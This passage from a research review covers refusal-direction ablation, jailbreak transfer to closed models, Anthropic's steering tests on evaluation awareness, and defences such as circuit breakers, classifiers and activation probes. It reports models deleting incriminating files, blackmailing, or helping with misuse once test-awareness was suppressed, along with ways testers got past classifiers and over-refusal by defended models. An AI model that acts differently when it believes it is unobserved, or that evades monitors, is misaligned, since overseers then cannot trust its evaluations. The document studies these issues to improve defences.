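In one of their tests, Angell and colleagues used surrogate models with the refusal direction ablated to guide a search for adversarial text. The resulting prompts transferred better from surrogates trained on the target's benign answers than from surrogates without that training. They did not compare this with a similar search without ablation, so the test does not show how much steering contributed.

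In this kind of attack, the attacker steers only the open model and sends text to the target, without transferring a steering vector. Success would show that access to one model's internals can help attackers find prompts that work on another, but not that the two models share a weakness.

### Transfer to closed models

Some transferred prompts have worked on closed models, though results vary widely. Gupta and colleagues cite Zou and colleagues (2023), whose attacks, prepared on an open model, raised a measure of harmful help by around 24 per cent on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. A paper from May 2026 reports that its best transferred attack succeeded 46.67 per cent of the time on GPT-4.1 and 18.67 per cent on GPT-5, while most other attacks scored zero.

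The lower figure for GPT-5 might reflect better safety training, but two models from one developer are too few to establish a trend. Neither set of results includes a closed model released in 2026, so both are a poor guide to how often transferred prompts work on current services.

An attack that fails on all of 100 independent requests could still have a true success rate of almost 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A score of zero also applies only to the attack tested. In the May 2026 figures, one attack had some success on a model that resisted most of the others.

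### Why the published rates mislead

Developers can update a closed model and its filters without changing the model's name, and may train against an attack after it becomes public. A rate measured in May may be wrong by October, and outsiders usually cannot retest the earlier version. Even an unchanged service may not give repeatable results. Angell and colleagues note that two versions of GPT-4 gave varying replies with the randomness setting at zero.

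The choice of judge affects measured transfer rates. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges often counted a reply as a successful jailbreak because it was not a refusal, even when it contained nothing harmful, and so significantly overestimated transfer. The error may also differ between the two models. For example, a closed model might give general safety advice where an open model refuses outright, and a weak judge could count the advice as a success.

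Selective publication can raise the rates further. Suppose researchers develop 50 versions of an attack, each with a true success rate of 5 per cent, and test each version on 50 requests. If the results are independent, there is about an 85 per cent chance that at least one version succeeds on six or more requests. Reporting only the best version would then give a rate of 12 per cent or higher. Testing that version again on new requests would correct the error. Readers cannot tell how many versions the researchers tried unless the researchers report the number.

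Papers that find no transfer may also be harder to publish, which would make transfer look more common than it is. But people who find a highly effective attack may keep it private to use it, sell it or give the developer time to respond. The published rates could therefore be too high for typical attacks and too low for the best ones.

Many experiments also test a model through its API, without the classifiers and account monitoring that the company may add to its consumer product. A prompt that works in the experiment could fail in the product, or lead to a suspended account after a few attempts. But a fixed set of prompts doesn't capture what a determined attacker can do by revising a prompt after each failure. To estimate the risk from a deployed service, researchers would need to test it with all its safeguards on, against attackers who can adapt.

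## Closed developers' steering tests on their own models

Developers' own tests are the most direct evidence of whether closed models respond to steering as open ones do. Anthropic describes several of these tests in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new Claude models. Most suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic has also suppressed refusal in at least two models, but to check whether they had knowledge of biology that they weren't showing because they refused, not to measure how often they would answer harmful requests.

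### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and so appear safer than it is. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organization that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that this evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Sometimes a model writes in its reply that the situation looks like a test, but it may also represent this internally without writing it, so reading the replies isn't enough to detect it. A developer with access to the activations can suppress the representation and see whether behaviour gets worse.

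Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports a steering experiment with 14 vectors. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these features had become more active on misalignment tests during training, and the researchers found the other six through less systematic searches. For each of the remaining four vectors, the researchers took a pair of short texts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real scenario, and subtracted the activations on one from those on the other.

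They then steered against each vector v at every token, with a strength s:

h′ = h − s v

Unlike directional ablation, this method subtracts a fixed amount. If an activation has 2 units along the direction and steering subtracts 5, the result is −3. Steering against the "fictional" vector could therefore go beyond removing the model's suspicion and push it towards treating a scenario as real.

The main test used 100 "honeypot" scenarios, which give the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Two other sets of scenarios tested whether the model would sabotage research or commit financial crimes. The table also includes results for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, where the card gives them.

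| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, steering against any of the 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. Most vectors led to misaligned actions in no more than 5 per cent of scenarios, and some led to none.

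Mishra and colleagues cite an 8 per cent misalignment rate for Claude 4.5 under one steering vector, but they wrongly give the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as the source. The figure matches the top of the range for Sonnet 4.5 and is not a typical result. It measures how often the model misbehaved in staged scenarios, not how often it answered harmful requests.

The measured rate is also imprecise. Eight misaligned actions in 100 scenarios are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval), which includes the older model's 11 per cent. Picking the highest of 14 results also tends to exaggerate the effect of the vector that produced it.

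As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of testing less than the chosen ones did and caused no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction would not produce the same effect. The control is weaker for the vectors made from pairs of texts, because the researchers did not adjust those to the same length.

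### What the Sonnet 4.5 results mean

In one honeypot scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention that it might be in a test. When the researchers steered against a vector for being tested, the model deleted the files. This suggests that the unsteered model had represented the scenario as a test without mentioning it. But steering may instead have damaged the model's reasoning, since it deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which Anthropic notes is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering.

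Alternatively, the vectors may mix evaluation awareness with something closer to ethics, so that suppressing one suppresses the other. The researchers consider this less likely because the text pairs do not mention good or bad behaviour, but they can't rule it out.

They also looked for the same relationship without steering. They ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each honeypot and checked whether four of the features predicted its behaviour. Among the replies that did not mention testing, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. Evaluation awareness therefore probably explains a small part of the model's natural variation in behaviour.

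The earlier version was also easier to steer into misconduct, and with some vectors it behaved worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that do not depend on recognizing tests. This is reasonable, though the final version might also have become harder to steer with these vectors.

In another experiment, a language model acting as an automated auditor held long conversations with Sonnet 4.5 in 50 invented situations. Steering against several of the vectors increased the behaviour that the auditor flagged, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. The model went along more with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, but it did not begin to pursue harmful goals of its own. Steering against a concept other than refusal can therefore make a closed model more compliant, as Li and colleagues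 found in open models.

### Repeating the test on later models

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed some training material it suspected of encouraging evaluation awareness, including scenarios resembling its honeypots. It then repeated the steering experiments with somewhat different vectors and tests.

Steering again reduced mentions of testing, but misaligned behaviour rose only slightly, and only in some settings. In the automated audits, steering with random features had a similar but weaker effect, so part of the increase probably came from steering itself rather than from the particular vectors chosen. Steering did not change the results of two of the three tests of misconduct by an autonomous agent. In the third, which gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, misconduct rose slightly with some of the chosen vectors but not with random features. On tests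 of deception and flattery, some vectors made the model behave worse and others better.

Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness affects behaviour less in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5, but says that the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable. They used different steering vectors, so the smaller effect could mean that the Opus 4.5 vectors capture the concept less well.

The results for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, were less reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes four vectors, all made from contrasting texts. The controls came from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. These controls match the vectors under test more closely than random features do, because the researchers made them the same way.

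The vector with the largest effect came from contrasting a description of an assistant in a test with a description of an assistant in a conversation. Steering against it moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits, to a level above that of unsteered Opus 4.5 but below that of unsteered Sonnet 4.5. Cooperation with users' misuse and with harmful system prompts increased most. The other vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. In the agent tests, misconduct stayed near zero with every vector.

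Anthropic gives two explanations for the increase in cooperation with misuse. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployments than in tests, in which case ordinary safety tests overstate how often it refuses. Or the model may recognize misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, which it would also do with a real request. The blogger Zvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this should not be so difficult to test.

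One way to tell the explanations apart would be to steer the model on harmful requests from real users. If it treats those as possible tests too, and steering makes it more compliant, the second explanation becomes more likely. Measuring how much the vector overlaps with the model's refusal direction would also help, since Li and colleagues found that this overlap predicted which vectors made open models easier to jailbreak.

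Steering also left some of the model's suspicion in place. Anthropic used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, to estimate how often Opus 4.6 represented the blackmail scenario as a test without mentioning it in writing. Steering nearly eliminated written mentions of testing and substantially reduced this unwritten recognition, which nevertheless remained fairly common. The experiment may therefore understate how badly the model would behave if it had no suspicion at all. Activation oracles can make mistakes, so it is uncertain how common the unwritten recognition remained.

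*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes an outside project that trains models to act differently when they are in an evaluation. Researchers who build such a model know how it behaves outside tests, so they can check whether steering brings out that behaviour. With Claude, they have no known behaviour to compare against. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reused contrasting prompts that Hua and colleagues published in 2025.

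Evaluation awareness remains a concern in newer models. Anthropic mentions "concerning hints" of it in Claude Opus 4.8 and describes it as significant and not always written out in Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reports in the Claude Sonnet 5 card that the model mentions testing significantly more often than earlier ones and that its internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. If recognizing a test makes a model more likely to refuse, published attack success rates for closed models may be too low, even for text attacks alone.

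### Steering emotions and personas

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company withheld from general release, describes steering tests on destructive actions. Early versions of the model sometimes took such actions while writing software, such as deleting files the user had not asked them to delete. The researchers cut off records of real sessions just before the destructive action, then let the model continue from there with different steering vectors added.

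Steering with vectors for calm, positive emotions such as "peaceful" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, and personas such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active, on average, just before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think.

This is good evidence that steering a single direction can increase or decrease a behaviour in a frontier model. It also shows that the effects of these directions are hard to predict from their labels. Anthropic found that features for "transgressive" actions could encourage such actions in some contexts and prevent them in others by making the transgression more salient. Korznikov and colleagues found feature labels similarly unreliable in an open model.

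### The refusal vectors in Opus 4.5 and 4.6

A model might do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge because it lacks the knowledge or because it holds back. To distinguish between these explanations, Anthropic steered Opus 4.5 against refusal vectors while it answered questions from LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology. The researchers computed the vectors much as Arditi and colleagues did. Performance did not change significantly. Anthropic repeated the test on Opus 4.6 with two refusal vectors and again found no significant effect.

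The LAB-Bench tests are published cases of a developer steering refusal in a closed frontier model, but they provide almost no evidence about jailbreaks. The scores would stay the same if the vectors had no effect on refusal, or if they removed it completely but the model had not been refusing these questions anyway. The tests did not apply the same vectors to requests that the model normally refuses and count the answers, which would be needed to distinguish the two cases.

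Anthropic can avoid refusals in its own tests without steering, by measuring dangerous capabilities on helpful-only versions of its models. It reports that on three tests concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, later versions of Opus 4.6 with ordinary safety training scored poorly because they often refused, while the helpful-only version did not refuse and scored highly. Anthropic therefore probably has little reason to remove refusal by steering, which might also disturb the abilities it wants to measure.

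Helpful-only training does not always remove refusal completely. Anthropic reports that the two most recent helpful-only versions of Opus 4.5 often refused on one biosecurity evaluation, although earlier ones had refused less than 10 per cent of the time.

With the same resources, the company could run a refusal-steering experiment fairly easily. It could compute a refusal direction for the released model, then test the model on a public set of harmful requests with and without that direction ablated. It could ablate a random direction as a control, and use the helpful-only version to see how the model answers with little or no training to refuse. The results would show whether the closed model shares the weakness that Arditi and colleagues found in open ones.

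### Comparison with open models

The lower rates in the Claude experiments don't show that Claude resists steering better than open models. The highest misalignment rate was 8 or 9 per cent, while the results of refusal ablation in open models often exceeded 60 per cent, but the Claude experiments mostly targeted a different concept and measured a different outcome. A model could behave well in nearly every honeypot and still answer most harmful requests after refusal ablation.

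The researchers were also not trying to cause as much harm as possible. In the experiments on Opus 4.5 and 4.6, they steered at roughly the highest strength that kept garbled or strange output negligible. This was well below the average length of the activations and far below the strengths that Korznikov and colleagues used on open models. An attacker with stolen weights could steer more strongly, test thousands of vectors and tolerate many failed replies, so Anthropic's rates are better read as lower bounds on what steering could do to these models.

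The tests show that Claude models, like open models, contain directions that researchers can find by subtracting activations, and that steering along them changes behaviour more than most controls do. The cards contain no evidence that frontier models store such concepts in a form that steering cannot affect. That makes it more plausible that refusal ablation would work on them, but refusal is a special case because developers train it deliberately and may try to make it robust. The results all come from one company, so they are not evidence about models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

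### Outside access to model internals

A developer that tests its own model chooses the vectors, the steering strength and the evaluations, and decides what to publish. Another team might choose differently and get different results. Anthropic says it tuned steering strengths for Sonnet 4.5 ad hoc, aiming for the largest visible effects that did not seriously degrade the model. It also says more systematic methods would increase confidence in the results.

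*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* makes the general case for letting outsiders do this work. As Mishra and colleagues summarize it, white-box access allows stronger attacks and more informative diagnoses than testing with text alone. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access, or information about how a developer built and deployed its model. In steering tests, an auditor could use white-box access to measure what a refusal vector does, and information about training would help explain why the effect differs between two versions of a model. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic recommends that white-box audits become a standard part of safety testing before release.

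The main objection is security. Each additional person or system with access to the weights increases the risk of a leak, and a developer can't recall weights once someone has copied them. But an auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights to test steering. Under the controlled access that Charnock and colleagues discuss, the auditor could submit a vector, the developer would apply it on its own computers, and the auditor would receive only the model's replies. Computing a vector also requires reading some activations, but the developer could limit how many and log every request.

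Developers also want to protect commercial secrets. Even the number of entries in an activation vector reveals the model's width, and a large collection of activations might help a competitor imitate the model. This is a reason to restrict what auditors can take away or publish about the model's design, but a much weaker reason to withhold a success rate, which doesn't reveal the architecture.

Outside testing without access to internals has already had some value. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.5 for eight days and found no instances of research sabotage, according to the summary Anthropic quotes. The findings in that summary are behavioural. For example, when the model answered without writing out its reasoning, it mentioned being in a test in 12.7 per cent of scenarios, compared with 26.5 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. But such mentions increased as training continued,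 and the finished model reached a level similar to Sonnet 4.5's. Auditors therefore need access to the version the developer will release, as well as to its internals.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Whether these pledges produce evidence about steering will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to do. If they can only send prompts and read internal reports, they will still rely on the developer for results like those above. They would need permission to compute and ablate the refusal direction themselves, on the released model, to find out whether refusal in a closed model depends on one direction. They would also need permission to publish the result even if it embarrassed the company.

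## Trials of API defences built on findings from open-weight models

If the developer of a closed model finds that steering easily stops it refusing, the developer can retrain the model to withstand steering, steer it towards refusal while it runs, add a monitor that doesn't rely on refusal, or restrict API features that give customers more than text access. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published results for monitors on their closed models. The evidence on retraining and defensive steering comes from open models, mostly small ones.

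### Retraining the model

Refusal training leaves in place the internal states that a model would use to answer harmful requests. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt those states. Their main method, representation rerouting, fine-tunes a model on harmful text and ordinary text at the same time. Let x be an activation on harmful text and y an activation on ordinary text, each before (old) and after (new) retraining. Training minimizes

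a · max(0, cos(x_old, x_new)) + b · ‖y_old − y_new‖

The left-hand term pushes activations on harmful text away from their original direction, and the right-hand term keeps activations on other text close to where they were. For example, if the activation on a harmful passage was (3, 4, 2) and retraining moves it to (4, −3, 0), the cosine similarity and the left-hand term are both zero. The later layers then can't easily turn the new activation into a coherent harmful answer, whether or not the model's refusal is working.

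In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this cut the average attack success rate from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent across plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. Scores on two sets of general ability tests fell by less than 1 per cent. One of the attacks perturbed the model's internal representations, much as activation steering does, and its success rate fell from 91.2 to 8.7 per cent. The training data did not include the attacks, but the researchers used attack examples from the same benchmark to choose their training settings.

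Later tests were less favourable. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reported that automated multi-turn attacks succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time on the same retrained model. Che and colleagues' biology tests showed that the method is also weak against tampering, though this matters mainly for open-weight releases.

Latent adversarial training takes a different approach. It attacks the model's activations during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Each round has two steps. An inner step looks for a perturbation ε that makes the model answer a harmful request when someone adds it to the activation h with strength λ:

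h′ = h + λ ε/‖ε‖

An outer step then adjusts the model's weights so that the model refuses despite the perturbation. This takes less compute than searching for adversarial prompts, because the inner step changes the activations directly.

The versions differ mainly in how they choose the perturbation ε. The one in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) searches for an ε that makes a particular harmful reply more likely. Another uses no search and sets ε to the average harmless activation minus the average harmful one, which is Arditi and colleagues' refusal vector with the sign reversed. This is probably the most direct use of their result as a defence, because it trains the model to refuse while the known attack is being applied.

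Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that both versions are too narrow, because each step trains against only one perturbation and so against one way of misbehaving. Their method searches for several perturbations at once. It measures the average shift each one causes in a deeper layer, and maximizes the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of these shifts. This rewards shifts that are large and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 3 score 6 if they are at right angles, but only about 4.2 if they are identical. On three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers report more varied harmful replies during training and better resistance to jailbreaks afterwards.

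However, varied perturbations do not necessarily cover real prompts. The non-surjectivity theorems imply that many of the perturbed states may be impossible to produce with any prompt. Training against those states could waste effort or make the model refuse too much.

In *Steering Beyond the Support*, a comparison by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), both kinds of retraining caused serious over-refusal. They tested three open models against six families of jailbreak and scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how specific and harmful it was. They also counted refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

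| Model | Defence | Average harm score | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 14.9 | 7.4% |
| | Circuit breakers | 3.9 | 49.0% |
| | Latent adversarial training | 5.1 | 38.4% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 59.7 | 1.7% |
| | Circuit breakers | 5.4 | 83.3% |
| | Latent adversarial training | 6.7 | 32.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 33.3 | 4.6% |
| | Circuit breakers | 5.7 | 35.5% |
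| | Latent adversarial training | 5.8 | 28.3% |

Zou and colleagues' ability tests would not have revealed this, because they contain few questions that a cautious model would refuse. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival defence and may not have tuned the others as well as their inventors would have. Even so, a provider could hardly sell a general assistant that refused a third of these questions.

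None of these trials used a closed model. The results give a developer reason to try retraining, but the developer would have to measure the benefit and the extra refusals on its own model, and test prompts and steering separately. In Mishra and colleagues' comparison, the Llama model with latent adversarial training resisted a text attack but not steering, which would be a good result for an API but a poor one for a model whose weights might leak.

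### Steering towards refusal

A provider can also run the steering attack in reverse. Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Always Refuse*, a short paper at the AAAI conference, computed a refusal vector from about 3,900 safe and 3,900 unsafe prompts. They added it to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model during the first few tokens of each reply. (They write the vector as the safe average minus the unsafe one. Adding that should weaken refusal, so they presumably reversed the sign when steering.)

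The reported rise in refusals of about 52 per cent and fall in attack success of about 40 per cent are relative changes. Refusals rose from 41.3 to 62.8 per cent, and attack success fell from 51.9 to 31.3 per cent, so the steered model still produced harmful content for almost a third of the prompts. A safety reminder in the prompt reduced attack success only to 47.3 per cent.

Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 5.2 to 7.1 per cent, but with only 210 such prompts, that is about four more refusals and could be chance. The paper includes a score for how coherent and inoffensive the replies were, but no test of knowledge or reasoning, so its claim that steering does not make the model less useful is largely untested.

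Other work gives reason to doubt that claim. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a feature linked to refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, and held it at a high value on every input. The table compares this steering, at two strengths, with a simple safety instruction in the system prompt.

| | No defence | Safety instruction | Weaker steering | Stronger steering |
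|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Guessing on MMLU would score 25 per cent, so the stronger setting removed most of what the test measures. The steered model was answering the questions wrongly, not refusing them. Steering with a feature for philosophy also lowered scores, in some cases by more, which suggests that this kind of steering is damaging in general. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model showed a similar trade-off. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts rose from 59.8 to 80.0 per cent, while its MMLU score fell from 68.0 to 59.1 per cent.

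Part of the difficulty is that a fixed edit affects every request, harmful or not. One alternative is to steer only when the activations look dangerous, but the provider has to know in advance what dangerous activations look like. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen and colleagues trained an existing method of this kind on one family of jailbreaks and tested it on others. On Mistral, the average harm score was 8.8 for the family used in training and 32.3 for the other five. Those five averaged 59 without steering, so the defence partly carried over.

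To cover jailbreaks that nobody has collected yet, they simulated them by perturbing activations, as in latent adversarial training. They then trained a small network f to give high values to activations associated with refusal. At run time, the defence moves each activation uphill on f in several small steps:

h_new = h + η ∇f(h)

The gradient ∇f(h) depends on the activation, so the push can be strong for a suspected jailbreak and close to zero for a harmless request. Training penalizes any gradient at harmless activations.

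Average harm scores fell to between 4.0 and 5.3 across the three models, about the same as with circuit breakers. The researchers trained the method without any jailbreak prompts, but it did about as well as the older steering method did after training on all six families. Models with the new defence refused 17 to 23 per cent of harmless questions, which was less than the retrained models but still several times the rate without a defence. The comparison of refusal rates probably favours the new method, since the researchers trained it on 500 questions from the benchmark they used to measure excessive refusals.

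Defensive steering has also worked against a different problem, indirect prompt injection. An AI agent that reads a web page or an email may find instructions in it from a stranger, and follow them as if they came from the user. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, looked for a direction d̂ that makes a model treat text as an instruction. The defence subtracts it from every token the agent retrieves, then restores the activation's original length:

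h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − s d̂)/‖h − s d̂‖

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, tested this on five open models of 8 to 106 billion parameters. On simulated office tasks, the attack success rate fell from 10–49 per cent to 0.6–7.9 per cent, and the models kept 93 to 100 per cent of their normal performance. An attacker that kept rewriting its injections did better, but its success rate still fell from 67 to 18 per cent and from 73 to 19 per cent on the two models tested most thoroughly.

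The defence was much weaker when the injection changed only a detail of a legitimate action, such as the contents of a form the agent was already filling in. An attack that searched over different wordings succeeded in 13 of 18 such cases, compared with all 18 without the defence. Russinovich's measurements suggest that the model determines these details later, as it writes them, when editing the retrieved text no longer helps. The method also doesn't protect against users who ask for harmful help, because it never edits the user's words.

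Closed providers could use any of these methods, since they control the computers that run their models. Anthropic's tests on Claude make it plausible that steering would have some effect, but they did not measure whether steering towards refusal stops jailbreaks in Claude or how much it would reduce Claude's abilities. None of the defensive trials above included a closed model.

### Why a monitor can outlast refusal

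The request and the answer are still harmful after a model's refusal has been removed, so a separate classifier with its own weights can still recognize both when it reads the conversation. This is true whether refusal failed because of a clever prompt, a customer's fine-tuning or the provider's own steering.

An activation probe has a less complete form of this independence, because it reads the same activations that the model uses. A linear probe multiplies an activation x by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result into a probability of harm:

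p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

In the earlier example, ablating the refusal direction changed the activation from (3, 4, 2) to (0, 0, 2). Suppose the third number represents how harmful the request is. A probe with weights (0, 0, 1) outputs 2 before and after the edit, so it still works. A probe with weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) outputs 5 before the edit and 0 after, because it detects refusal instead of harm.

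Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the more useful kind of probe is possible, but Ball and colleagues' results suggest that jailbreaks often weaken the signal it would detect. A provider therefore has to test whether a probe still works under attack.

Neither kind of monitor protects a model whose weights have leaked.

### Classifiers on Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. One classifier checked the user's input, and another checked Claude's reply as it was being written and could stop it partway through. The system dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and left other harms to other safeguards.

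Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but only because an error let testers see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the response.

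The prototype also refused too many legitimate requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version. It tested this version automatically on jailbreaks held out from training, whereas the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the stricter prototype. Claude alone refused 14 per cent of the automated attacks, and the guarded system refused over 95 per cent. The classifiers therefore stopped at least 81 of every 86 attempts that Claude alone would have let through, or about 94 per cent. This is direct evidence from a closed model that a monitor can stop attacks the model fails to refuse. The practical version raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent.

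Later testers got past this generation by disguising requests or replies so that neither looked harmful on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied two such attacks to a difficult science exam, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. Refusal ablation in open models, by contrast, barely lowered most test scores. An attacker who gets past a closed service in this way may therefore have a less capable assistant than the model's score without the attack suggests.

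Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with the request that led to it. To save money, Anthropic then had a cheap classifier screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final version, a linear probe on Claude's own activations does the screening. The next table compares the versions. In it, a "serious flaw" means an attack that got useful answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions.

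| System | Computing cost, relative to previous generation | Serious flaws found | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A probe saves computation by reusing activations the model has already computed. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. If the previous generation added roughly 24 per cent to the computation needed to run the model, as in Sharma and colleagues' tests, the final system would add less than 1 per cent.

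The probe also did well on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. With a threshold that would flag 0.1 per cent of a public set of ordinary conversations, it missed harmful answers in about 1.4 per cent of the exchanges, almost matching a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. But these were recorded attacks, written by people who were not trying to evade the probe.

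During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system's probe passed about 5.5 per cent of live traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the rate of mistaken refusals should be lower. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05 per cent with the older design's 0.38 per cent from 2025, but their own implementation of that design flagged only 0.073 per cent, and two of the intermediate systems flagged less than the final one. The final system improves on the older design mainly by using much less computation.

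The evidence that the final system is also harder to attack is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak. At the previous generation's rate, their 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious flaws on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The difference could therefore be luck, and the trials are harder to compare because Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of them. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system when it lacked the probe.

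### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind. The probes monitor Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations while it processes a prompt, to detect attempts at cyberattacks. These are hard to detect because an attacker and a security engineer may ask nearly the same question.

Simple probes failed badly on long prompts. A probe that averages its score over all tokens can miss a short harmful passage in a large body of code. If 10 consecutive tokens score 5 and the other 99,990 score −1, the average is about −1, which looks harmless. A probe that averages over every run of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest result gets 5. The researchers chose a probe of this kind, with learned weights inside each run. The table compares its errors, in per cent, with those of a simple averaging probe and of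 Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Very long ordinary prompts | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
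| Attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten by another model | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The chosen probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. In the main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have a lower overall error than any probe, although Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tested. The best results came from combining a probe with a language model. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash, the overall error was lower than for either alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The margins of error are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

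Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests contain 100 attacks. At its error rates for short attacks and ordinary coding requests, the chosen probe would catch about 91 of those attacks and wrongly flag about 7,000 harmless requests. A provider that refused every flagged request would mostly refuse innocent customers, which is why both companies use probes to decide which requests to examine further.

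Google DeepMind has used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. This confirms that the technique is practical on a closed service, but the error rates above come from prepared test sets, and the paper does not report the deployed probes' accuracy. The researchers also say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. The probe missed 42.5 per cent of rewritten attacks, which supports this.

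### API features beyond text

Some API features give customers part of the access that a text-only service withholds. The mildest example is token probabilities, which show how close the model came to answering even when it refuses. This makes it more efficient to search for jailbreak prompts that work. A provider can round the probabilities, show only a few of them, or leave them out.

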